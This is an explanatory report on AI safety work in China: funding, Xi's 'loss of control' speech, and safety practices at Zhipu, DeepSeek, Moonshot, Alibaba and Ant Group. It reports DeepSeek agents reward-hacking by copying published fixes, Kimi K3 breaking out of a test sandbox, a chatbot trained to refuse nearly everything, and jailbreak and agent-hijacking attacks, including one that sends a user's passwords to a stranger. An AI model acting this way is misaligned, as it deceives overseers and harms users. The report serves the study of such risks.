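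### Non-profits and careers

Philanthropy would be a significant change because China has few independent non-profits working on AI safety. In the United States, people with an unpopular idea needed only to persuade a rich donor, and much of the Western field began this way. Labenz found that Chinese non-profits face stricter approval and mostly provide conventional social services. Most safety researchers therefore work in universities and depend on academic careers.

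This affects what researchers are willing to discuss. A professor who has written many safety papers told Labenz that his colleagues did not exchange estimates of the probability of catastrophe over lunch. He considered *AI 2027*, an American scenario about a race to superintelligence, too political to read. Labenz also found Chinese safety work less speculative and more concerned with reliability and protecting minors. But a careful professor can study deception or self-replication without mentioning extinction, so not mentioning it is only weak evidence about what researchers believe.

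An early attempt to count the people in the field appeared on LessWrong, an English-language forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. In April 2023, Lao Mein, a pseudonymous writer, posted *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, which identified one significant organisation, Concordia AI, and described it as only trying to build up the field. Lao Mein wrote that only one group in China did technical alignment research and that its founder paid for everything himself. The group, CSAGI, replied that shortages of money and people were slowing its work. A month later, in *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people had jobs in AI safety in China and that fewer than ten worked on technical alignment.

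The guesses were much too low if university laboratories count. Tsinghua's CoAI group published its safety test for Chinese chatbots in the same month as the first post, and the Peking University group released BeaverTails two months after the second. Lao Mein had looked mainly at forums linked to effective altruism, a movement whose donors supported much early safety research in the West. A Chinese professor with a dozen students and no interest in that movement would not have appeared there. Readers also complained that the first post gave almost no evidence. The figures are more believable as a guess about the number of jobs outside universities that are entirely about AI safety.

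According to Lao Mein, coworkers who heard about AI risk typically found it interesting and said they might change jobs if a company paid well for such work, then went back to what they were doing. On this account, the main obstacle was a lack of jobs, which donors or the state could fix more easily than a lack of belief in the risk.

Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who studied interpretability, told Sixth Tone that safety work might not help his career. He estimated that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he could not get enough funding, especially from industry. Any headcount of the field is difficult to interpret when active researchers like Fu work on safety only part-time. His case does not show how common this was, and conditions at large mainland laboratories may have been better.

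There have been signs of improvement since then. In 2026, Concordia AI announced that it was hiring seven people to expand its research, events and testing. Seven jobs would have been a large addition to the 10 to 20 that Lao Mein imagined in the whole country three years earlier.

### Where the money comes from

In December 2023, the state announced a grant programme for the safety and evaluation of generative AI. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu also introduced measures that year to promote AGI and large models, and some of the measures called for research on aligning AGI with human intentions. Sixth Tone reported no funding amounts for the grant programme or the local measures, and it was then too early to tell whether the programme would change much.

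More is known about the money companies spend to get their products approved. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* (March 2026) describes posing as a student start-up and asking online sellers for help with the registration that public AI services need. The sellers quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for a generative AI product. Some cities give registered companies subsidies that can reach millions of yuan, so the fee may be a good investment. Part of the public money connected with AI safety therefore rewards companies for passing a check focused mainly on content, and they can spend it on things other than safety.

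A much larger figure comes from BotSmart, a company that sells compliance services. It put China's "AI safety market" at 89 billion yuan in 2024 and predicted 242 billion by 2028. ChinaTalk doubted both the numbers and the assumption that regulation would keep expanding. The forecast also has an arithmetical problem. BotSmart gives an annual growth rate of 22.3%, but reaching 242 billion from 89 billion in four years would require

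(242/89)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 28%.

The claimed size of the market is also hard to reconcile with the prices. Companies had completed a little over 6,000 registrations by early 2026. If each had cost 80,000 yuan, the highest price quoted, the total for all years would be about 480 million yuan, or roughly half of one percent of what BotSmart claimed for 2024 alone. The remainder could include ordinary cybersecurity products, which the word 安全 also covers, or the staff and filters that large companies pay for themselves. In either case, BotSmart's figure is useless as a measure of spending on alignment.

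Some of the better Chinese firms fund research. RealAI, a Tsinghua spin-off, now helps clients with registration and also publishes papers on safety. It would not tell ChinaTalk how many customers it had. Western evaluation companies depend more on voluntary demand, and philanthropy pays for much of the deeper research. Chinese firms have steadier customers but little reason to test for biological misuse or deception unless regulators or clients ask.

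The evidence here is much weaker than the evidence on papers. It rests largely on a pseudonymous forum post, one man's estimate of his own working hours, a visitor's memory of a launch event and the claims of people with services to sell. These sources all measure different things, so they cannot establish how fast funding or employment has grown since 2021. A list of National Natural Science Foundation grants by topic and year would be a good start, ideally with the number of doctoral students each group supports. For now, it is reasonable to believe little more than that there are more safety jobs than in 2023.

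### Xi Jinping and "loss of control"

On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at WAIC in Shanghai, his most detailed public discussion of AI so far. Nine days earlier he had told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", a sharper warning than before, according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). In Shanghai he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. He said AI must always remain under human control and measures against "loss of control" (失控) must keep improving.

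Chinese experts called for human control of AI before Xi did. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) traces the standard wording to the ethical norms of 2021, written by a government advisory committee under Xue Lan. Two years later the wording appeared in China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which carried Xi's personal authority. Xue later signed IDAIS statements and helped build CnAISDA, so experts have evidently influenced China's leaders as well as being influenced by them.

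"Loss of control" is more disputed. Sheehan warns that the related word "controllable" has changed its meaning. In the 2010s, officials used it for a vague idea of state control over AI technology. From the early 2020s, some documents referred explicitly to human control of AI, and people now also use the word for the control of industrial systems. A sceptic can add that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with content, though its name sounds more like disaster planning.

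In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies took 失控 to mean AI systems going wrong. She believed it was Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but thought it unclear whether Chinese leaders shared the international field's concern with alignment. An essay published the day before in the party's main theoretical journal had discussed human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power. Labenz accepted that the party wants social control but thought it cynical to read the speech as only about that.

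The Chinese wording supports Labenz on this point. The official English says only that China should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". A more literal translation says that the faster AI advances, "the more rapidly safeguards against loss of control must improve". That would be a strange way to describe censorship, and it closely resembles Zhou's principle that safety should rise with capability. The sentence still leaves unclear whether Xi meant a model with the wrong aims, an agent that malfunctions in a power station, or both.

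The ambiguity of "loss of control" may be convenient for researchers. Sheehan points out that applicants for major grants benefit from connecting their projects to Xi's words. Both a laboratory studying deceptive models and a company selling content filters can now do so. Officials will have to choose which to fund, and their choices will be better evidence of what the term means in practice than further analysis of the speech.

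The early growth of AI safety research in Chinese universities was probably not a response to signals from national leaders, although Labenz guessed that such signals might explain why universities took up the subject so quickly. The 2021 article, BAAI's conference and the first IDAIS meeting all came before the Central Committee's call for AI safety oversight in July 2024, and the number of papers had already risen sharply by the time Xi spoke in Shanghai. Official support probably mattered more for CnAISDA, whose founders needed permission to represent the country. It may also have reassured academics that the subject was respectable, which is hard to measure but important in a system where careers depend on institutions.

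The speech may affect regulation first. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers can publish. Such rules would bring more business to testing companies fairly quickly. Whether they also lead to funding for research like Fu's on the inner workings of models depends on what regulators decide to test.

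## Safety work at the model start-ups: Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot

AI companies decide which safeguards go into the models people use. The start-ups Zhipu AI (Z.ai), DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, let anyone download the weights of leading models. In 2024, Zhipu and DeepSeek wrote about alignment in technical papers that contained no safety test results. By October 2026, Zhipu had delayed releasing a model's weights because of the model's hacking ability, and Moonshot had removed hacking material from a model's training data.

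### ChatGLM and a narrow definition of safety

Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who helped develop Zhipu's models, has expressed interest in the "superalignment" of systems smarter than people. In April 2024 he co-wrote an alignment paper on a more modest subject. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zhipu's free chatbot was trained to give answers that people prefer. The company worked closely with Tsinghua on this, and nine of the 11 authors were affiliated with the university.

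Annotators saw a prompt and two answers, and chose the better one after considering helpfulness and safety. An answer counted as unsafe if it contained harmful or toxic content, or content that might provoke controversy. This is a definition of content safety, which could cover instructions for making a weapon but not a model that misleads its overseers or resists correction.

Zhipu's annotators made 221,866 comparisons, each a single judgement of overall quality. The company's reward model gives one score, so nobody can tell how much of it reflects safety. Safe RLHF, by contrast, scores helpfulness and harm separately.

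Most of the paper is about making RLHF work in a product. People tend to prefer longer answers, for example, so a reward model can learn to reward length instead of quality. Hou and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in length. Within each group, they kept equal numbers of pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer and pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one, so that length alone no longer predicted the preference.

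The reward model also gave higher scores to some kinds of task than to others. To correct for this, Hou and colleagues compared each new answer *y* to a prompt *x* with a reference answer *y*ᵣₑf that they had generated beforehand:

reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*ᵣₑf) − β log[π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)]

Here *r* is the reward model's score. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. It compares the probability π that the model in training gives to the answer with the original model's probability π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a dull poem scores 3.0 and its reference answer 3.1, while an excellent maths answer scores 1.5 and its reference answer 0.9. Before the penalty, the poem's reward is −0.1 and the maths answer's is 0.6.

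The training improved the chatbot modestly. On AlignBench, a set of 683 Chinese questions that GPT-4 marks out of ten, the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 6.37 to 6.75. In a test with 400 instructions, human judges preferred the new version 30% of the time and the old one 15%, and called the rest ties. The new version's answers were about a quarter longer, which may have raised its AlignBench score, since GPT-4 tends to give long answers higher marks.

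The categories in these tests include mathematics, writing and role play, but not safety. Hou and colleagues write that the training made the chatbot's answers safer, but they did not measure this. The reward model agreed with people on only 65% of new comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing, so it predicted their overall preferences only roughly.

A suitable safety test already existed. Huang Minlie, another co-author, led the Tsinghua group that had ranked an earlier ChatGLM model for safety the year before, and running the group's public prompts again would have taken little work. The paper probably omits such a test because its aim was to show how to make a popular product more pleasing. It can reasonably be counted as an alignment paper, although it contains no evidence about safety.

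### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu's later statements were more specific. It joined the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and in 2026 it helped Concordia AI write a framework for managing the risks of open models. In August 2026, it held back a release.

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, at first only through its coding products and its paid interface for developers. It promised to publish the weights about two weeks later, after more safety evaluation and "hardening", according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The underlying model was the same as in GLM-5.2. Zhipu had scaled up the later training, in which a model practises tasks, and it said that hacking ability had risen faster than expected. These are the company's own figures:

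| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed with a two-hour budget | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed with a six-hour budget | 39 | 130 |

GLM-5.3 was less impressive in general knowledge. It answered 42.3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, scoring below older Grok and Claude models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company's model can evidently be close to the best in a dangerous speciality while the company is still catching up overall.

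Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these protections, only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, and a little further training may remove them.

The delay also gave Zhipu time to warn people about flaws in their software. Zhipu had worked with Chinese security teams and used its systems to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu considered more than 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, while My Big Plunge gives 1,097 as "medium-to-high", a less severe rating. Only 53 were public at the launch, and Zhipu was keeping the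 rest secret while it notified the projects. Software makers often get about 90 days to fix a reported flaw, so the two-week delay was probably too short for many of them.

A researcher at Concordia AI told reporters that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Concordia AI had worked with Zhipu on the open-model framework, so it was not a detached observer. The delay also helped Zhipu commercially, because anyone who wanted the model had to use Zhipu's services for two weeks, and the warning about the model's hacking ability was good publicity.

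Zhipu announced an approximate release date for the weights before it had finished the evaluation, so it evidently expected to release them, and it did later in August. The delay is better evidence that Zhipu has adopted a new precaution than that it would keep a dangerous model closed. But Zhipu will find it harder to release a more capable model without explaining what it tested, now that it has cited safety as a reason for a delay.

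### DeepSeek's own safety figures

DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on its V2 model named alignment as a goal but gave no safety benchmark results. The company signed the Chinese industry commitments in December 2024 and released R1 the following month. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, wrote that as Chinese systems improved, the chance that one could cause global harm increased.

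DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 in September 2025, when the R1 paper appeared in *Nature*. People had been downloading the model for eight months by then, so the evaluation came too late to help the first users decide whether to use it. Peer review may be one reason it appeared then, since journal reviewers can ask for tests that a company would leave out of its own report.

DeepSeek's own technical papers report that jailbreaks succeeded up to three times as often against its model as against equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, an article in China Media Project's newsletter Lingua Sinica. The figure is more convincing than a favourable one would be, because a company has little reason to publish an unflattering result unless it is true.

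DeepSeek said that a "risk control system" dealt with the problem. If the system runs on DeepSeek's servers, as Lingua Sinica assumes, it has no effect when people run the downloaded weights themselves. China Media Project's staff also doubted that it worked on DeepSeek's own website. In about five minutes, they obtained instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon, using a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. They got similar answers from Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, but OpenAI closed their accounts after a single attempt.

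Their test was informal. Lingua Sinica does not report how many attempts they made or how anyone checked that the instructions were accurate, and a list of ingredients is far from a usable weapon. But the test does show that an old, well-known trick still got past whatever protection the site had.

### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

The same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former US safety institute, published its own evaluation of R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared the three models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

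Some of the tests concerned agent hijacking, in which an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it is working on. For example, an agent asked to summarise a user's emails might follow an instruction in one of them to send the user's passwords to a stranger. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were far more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on the American models. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the DeepSeek models were also much easier to jailbreak.

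The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a hijacking, so companies that build on DeepSeek's models have a direct interest in the hijacking results even if they trust all their customers. Downloads of the models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so many developers may have been exposed to this weakness.

CAISI had a political reason to look for faults. President Trump's AI Action Plan, which aimed partly to secure American leadership in AI, had called for evaluations of foreign systems. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, called reliance on DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). NIST's official summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, combines the security results with complaints about cost, performance and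 censorship.

Bias would more easily affect CAISI's choice of models and tests than its counts of successful attacks. Some of the choices look reasonable, since V3.1 was recent and the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open like DeepSeek's models, as well as closed models. But CAISI included no other Chinese models, so its results can't show whether DeepSeek was unusually careless or typical of Chinese developers.

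DeepSeek's own figures support CAISI's finding on jailbreaks. For the hijacking finding, a repeat test by a team from a country with less at stake would be more useful than more argument about CAISI's motives.

### Reward hacking in DeepSeek's agents

In 2026, DeepSeek wrote more about reward hacking, a problem it encountered while training its own agents. For example, an agent asked to repair software might find and copy the fix that the programmers later published. The repaired program passes the tests, so the agent gets its reward, and training makes it more likely to look for a published fix next time.

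*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models did this when they could use tools. It compared conventional chat models with models that had gone through much more reinforcement learning:

| Developer | Conventional model | More reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.6% (V3) | 13.9% (R1-Zero) |
| OpenAI | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 6.8% (o1) |
| Google | 0.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 4.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

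The DeepSeek pair is the most informative comparison because both models started from the same base. But their later training differed in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. The gap also doesn't show that DeepSeek's products cheated more than its rivals', since R1-Zero was an experimental version without the final refinement the other models had.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a newer model, acknowledges that agents "frequently" attempted reward hacking or accidentally crashed their environment during training. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that contains these agents. The paper has more than 100 authors, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. One unit of the system runs about three million sandboxes a day, each an isolated environment where an agent can write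 files and run programs.

Huang and colleagues treat the agents as untrustworthy. The servers that train the model have no direct network connection to the sandboxes, and every request must pass through a single gateway. Each sandbox also has its own rules about what the agent may do to files and which outside sites it may reach. In one example, the agent may download software from one public library but not another. If an agent crashes its environment, the training program counts the attempt as a failure and sends a warning signal.

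These measures can affect the model's behaviour as well as contain it, because training never rewards copying an answer if the agent never succeeds in doing so. But the rules block only the routes that DeepSeek has thought to close. Huang and colleagues accept that no single mechanism can prevent all misbehaviour, and they rely on monitoring to discover new kinds, according to UDN's *DeepSeek 推「沙盒」平台 防AI代理作弊* ("DeepSeek launches 'sandbox' platform to stop AI agents cheating"). The restrictions also no longer apply once the company releases the weights, because the model then runs on other people's computers.

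The phone maker Xiaomi found the same problem and tried to change the model more directly. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi took cases where the model had cheated and made it reconsider the faulty reasoning, rewrite that step and continue honestly. The company trained the model on these corrected examples and also screened the tasks for loopholes. It reported that the examples improved alignment.

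Both companies had a commercial reason to do this work, since copying answers doesn't teach a model to write software. In their abstract, Huang and colleagues list faster set-up and better use of memory as the main benefits, and give no figure for any fall in cheating. Still, this research is closer to the problem of loss of control than most of the start-ups' published safety work, because it deals with a model that maximises its score instead of doing what its developers intended. A title search for "safety" or "alignment" would not find it.

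### Moonshot removes hacking data

The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in 2026. NIST reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack systems or develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.

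K3 also broke out of a test environment belonging to the British institute, but did not try to break into other companies' websites. Luz Ding and Mark Anderson's article *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* mentions this alongside that summer's attacks on outside sites by American models.

In October 2026, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's ability to attack computer systems. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments while keeping the model's general coding skills. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

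On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. This comparison isolates the effect of the precautions better than a comparison with an older model would. However, the filtered model still did better than its predecessor, and nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

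Leaving knowledge out of a model, as Ji and colleagues at Peking University suggested, is a more durable safeguard for open weights than teaching the model to refuse, because removing refusals doesn't restore what the model never learned. However, someone with the weights and a collection of hacking examples can still teach it, and the coding skills that Moonshot kept would make this easier. A useful test would give outside experts the weights and a modest budget, and measure how much of the 9.5-point gap they could close.

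Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative to other models, so it allows Moonshot to release stronger models as the best ones improve. If the "frontier" includes models that American companies offer only to selected customers, Moonshot could publish weights almost as capable as a system that its developer considers too dangerous for general release.

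The announcement came a week after the government proposed export controls on AI tools for attacking computer systems. Retraining a model of this size normally takes more than a week, so Moonshot had probably begun before the draft became public. It may have known about the controls in advance, or it may have been reacting to the K3 tests. Concordia AI did not expect the controls to end open releases. If it is right, companies like Moonshot would still have good reason to find safer ways to release models openly.

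### Does the race to catch up explain the difference?

A common explanation for thin safety work at start-ups is that they are trying to catch up with richer rivals and can't spare the engineers or the computing power. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) described leaders who took safety more seriously but were also acutely worried about falling further behind the United States. Contributors to Lawfare, an American website on law and security, reported that nearly every AI researcher they met in China complained about a lack of computing power. Several people at the 2026 WAIC told Asia Society that American chip restrictions can harm safety by leaving laboratories with less computing power for testing.

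The early record fits this explanation. Neither ChatGLM-RLHF nor DeepSeek's V2 report included a safety benchmark, and the evaluation of R1 came long after its release. The only companies on Concordia AI's list of key safety groups in May 2024 were Microsoft and ByteDance. DeepSeek's figures also suggest that a model from Alibaba, a far richer company, was harder to jailbreak.

A chip shortage is a less convincing explanation for the missing tests. Zhipu had GPT-4 mark the answers to 683 questions about writing, mathematics and other subjects, and a few thousand safety prompts would not have been a serious expense. People in the Chinese industry also have an interest in blaming chip restrictions, since they want them lifted. The shortage could matter more for expensive work, such as training a second version of a large model to measure a safeguard's effect, but Moonshot, a start-up, published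 a comparison of this kind.

The large companies were not reliably better. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that China's official testing institute had examined coding models from companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In autumn 2026, at about the same time as Moonshot's decision, Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship model and Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its own. About two months before the export proposal, Zhipu had already delayed GLM-5.3, so neither a company's wealth nor that proposal can explain all these decisions.

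The cases from 2026 suggest that catching up can eventually lead to more safety work. A developer has little reason to delay releasing a model that is poor at hacking, but once the model can find serious flaws in widely used software, the developer has to think about victims, regulators and its own liability. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. Zhipu gave a similar reason for its delay, saying that hacking ability had grown faster than expected.

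DeepSeek fits the original explanation best, because R1 was already among the world's leading open models when the company released it without safety results. Such omissions can have lasting effects because a developer can't recall an open model. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. But DeepSeek has also put considerable engineering effort into controlling agents that cheat, a problem whose fix improves both safety and capability. The race seems to have discouraged mainly the safety work that neither improved the product nor helped it through registration.

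## Safety work at Alibaba, Ant Group, Tencent and ByteDance

Alibaba runs online shops, Ant Group a payment service, Tencent the messaging app WeChat, and ByteDance the video platforms Douyin and TikTok. Such businesses need staff to catch fraud, keep out hackers and remove illegal posts, whether or not they have a chatbot. ByteDance's trust and safety team, for example, handled platform policy and content moderation, according to The Korea Times (2025).

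Some of the companies also studied robustness before ChatGPT. In 2019, Tencent researchers worked with Tsinghua's TSAIL group on an attack that needed only a face-recognition system's yes-or-no decisions. Such an attack can start with a picture that the system accepts as the victim and make many small changes to it so that it looks more like the attacker, keeping each change only if the system still accepts the picture. Companies that let customers pay or log in with their faces have good reason to test how well this works.

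In ETO's broad count for 2019 to 2024, Tencent and Alibaba published more safety articles than any other Chinese companies. Neither was on Concordia AI's May 2024 list of key frontier safety groups. When language models arrived, Chinese developers mostly put safety and alignment under company-wide compliance, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* ("ByteDance sets up AI safety and alignment department to guard against AI agent risks").

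### Alibaba's two reports

In December 2023, Alibaba published a report on AI governance that covered robustness, human values and watermarks for AI output. Tencent published a similar report a month later. Concordia AI wrote in *The State of AI Safety in China* that these were the first major reports on frontier risks from Chinese developers that it knew of.

Alibaba described its own practice in more detail in April 2025, in a joint report with a standards institute under the industry ministry. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, Alibaba first trains its models on example answers chosen to fit Chinese rules and culture. It then uses direct preference optimisation, a simpler relative of RLHF that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Before release, staff attack the model with two in-house tools. Moyu simulates real use, and RedChain automatically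 writes attacks in several languages, with images or over several turns.

When a user asks a common question, the service can return an approved answer from a library. Otherwise, filters check both the question and the model's reply. Such a library could produce stock statements like those China Media Project received from other companies' models when it asked about Uyghur culture.

Concordia AI praised the report as unusually open for a large Chinese developer, but found that most of the measures served to comply with Chinese rules and that the report left out catastrophic risks. Concordia AI discloses that it has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, so its criticism is probably stronger evidence than its praise.

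Nine of the 15 models in CAICT's July 2025 coding tests were Alibaba's, according to ChinAI. CAICT rated only four of the 15 below medium risk, so it must have rated at least five of Alibaba's as medium or high risk.

### How Qwen3Guard works

In 2025 Alibaba also released Qwen3Guard, a set of free models that check other models' input and output for harmful content. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions. The generative version reads a whole prompt or answer and writes a verdict of safe, unsafe or controversial, with a category of harm. For an answer, it also notes whether the chatbot refused. The streaming version checks each token (a word or part of a word) as the chatbot produces it, so a service can stop a dangerous answer partway through.

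The categories are violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright and jailbreaks, the last of which applies only to prompts. They cover content safety and some misuse, such as instructions for weapons or hacking. None deals with a model that deceives its overseers or resists shutdown.

The Qwen Team trained the generative version on more than 1.19 million examples, about 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team collected many of these answers from models without it. It also paired dangerous prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. The team labelled unlabelled data using votes from several Qwen models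 and compared a sample of the labels with human judgements.

To find controversial examples, the team split the data in half and trained two classifiers on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. This made one classifier stricter than the other. Both then labelled the second half, and the team marked any example on which they disagreed as "controversial". The team then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. An operator can treat controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode), for example in a children's app, or as safe (loose mode), for example in a research tool.

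### What the scores show

The report uses the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged items that are really harmful, with recall *R*, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

The table shows average scores for the largest generative version and three rivals. A classifier with a precision of 90% and a recall of 60% would score 72. The Qwen Team reports the first row, for which it used the better-scoring mode on each test. The second row averages the model's scores in strict mode.

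| Classifier | English prompts | English answers | Chinese prompts | Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, better mode for each test | 90.0 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode throughout | 86.2 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 85.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 87.0 | 74.0 | 68.4 | 62.5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 85.8 | 79.9 | 55.1 | 61.5 |
| Meta's LlamaGuard3-8B | 79.4 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 62.2 |

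Choosing the mode after seeing the results favours Qwen3Guard, since its rivals had only one mode. With one mode throughout, it no longer leads on English prompts. The choice is partly justified, because the tests define harm differently and a real operator would choose a mode knowing its own policy. Qwen3Guard's lead on answers doesn't depend on the choice of mode.

Much of Qwen3Guard's lead on Chinese prompts comes from a political test that Alibaba made itself. Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 on it in strict mode, and its rivals scored between 6 and 48. But 862 of the 1,412 prompts were harmful by Alibaba's standard, so a program that flagged every prompt would have scored about 76. Without this test, Qwen3Guard averages 78.0 in strict mode and PolyGuard averages 78.5. The foreign classifiers did badly on the political test largely because their makers had not designed them to detect what Alibaba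 counts as political harm.

As defined, that category covers only deliberate and demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, history or public figures. Users can't tell from the definition how the classifier treats true statements that the authorities dislike, but outside researchers could usefully test this.

Others have started to use the classifier. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, includes the 8-billion-parameter version. The Qwen Team relied on academic work, including test data from Peking University's BeaverTails and Safe RLHF.

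### Using the classifier to train a chatbot

The Qwen Team also used a smaller Qwen3Guard model to reward a chatbot during training. In the simplest version, the chatbot received 1 point if both its reasoning and its answer were safe and 0 otherwise, and it soon learned to refuse nearly everything.

A second version added a model that scores helpfulness. If that score is *W*, the chatbot's reward was:

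- min(−10, *W*) if the reasoning or the answer was unsafe
- min(−5, *W*) if the chatbot refused
- *W* otherwise

For example, an unsafe answer with a helpfulness score of 3 receives −10, a refusal with a score of 1 receives −5, and a safe, useful answer with a score of 2 keeps its 2 points. The chatbot therefore learns to give a safe answer if it can find one and to refuse otherwise. Developers set these penalties by hand, whereas Safe RLHF adjusts the weight on harm during training.

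These results are for Qwen3-4B when it reasons before answering. Two other models judged safety, because a chatbot trained to be rated safe by Qwen3Guard might have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's mistakes.

| Training | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refused | Score on GPQA, a science test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
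| Safety reward only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 53.1% |
| Safety, helpfulness and refusals | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 51.2% |

The combined reward greatly improved safety without increasing refusals, though one judge still rated about 3% of the answers unsafe and the other about 17%. The science score fell by nearly five points, which is hard to reconcile with the report's claim that the model "retains high general capability". The training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the results provide little evidence about resistance to new kinds of attack.

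### Ant Group's 20%

In December 2023, Ni Xingjun, a senior vice president of Ant Group, said that nearly 20% of the technical staff working on its large models were engaged in ethics work. He also said Ant had put people and computing power into assessing the models' risks and defending against them. The share he claimed was at the top of the range that senior figures in Chinese AI had proposed a month earlier.

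Concordia AI could not verify the 20% figure, and described ethics practices inside Chinese companies as largely a black box. The percentage is of little use without the size of the team. "Ethics" could include studying deception, checking training data for political content or filling in registration forms, and someone who spends one afternoon a week on such work could be counted the same as a full-time researcher. A list of posts, with the share of time each person spends on safety, would settle most of these questions.

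There is some evidence that Ant had real expertise. In April 2024, the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation set up under a UN framework, published two international standards for testing AI security. The one on large language models had only Ant employees as lead authors. Specialists from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Tencent and other organisations helped write or review the standards.

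Concordia AI thought this partly supported Ni's claim. It shows that Ant employed people who could write a standard that foreign competitors took seriously, but a handful of specialists can do that. The standard mainly covered defence against adversarial attacks, a natural subject for a payments company. The other standard contained the tests most closely related to loss of control, five on AI systems with "excessive agency".

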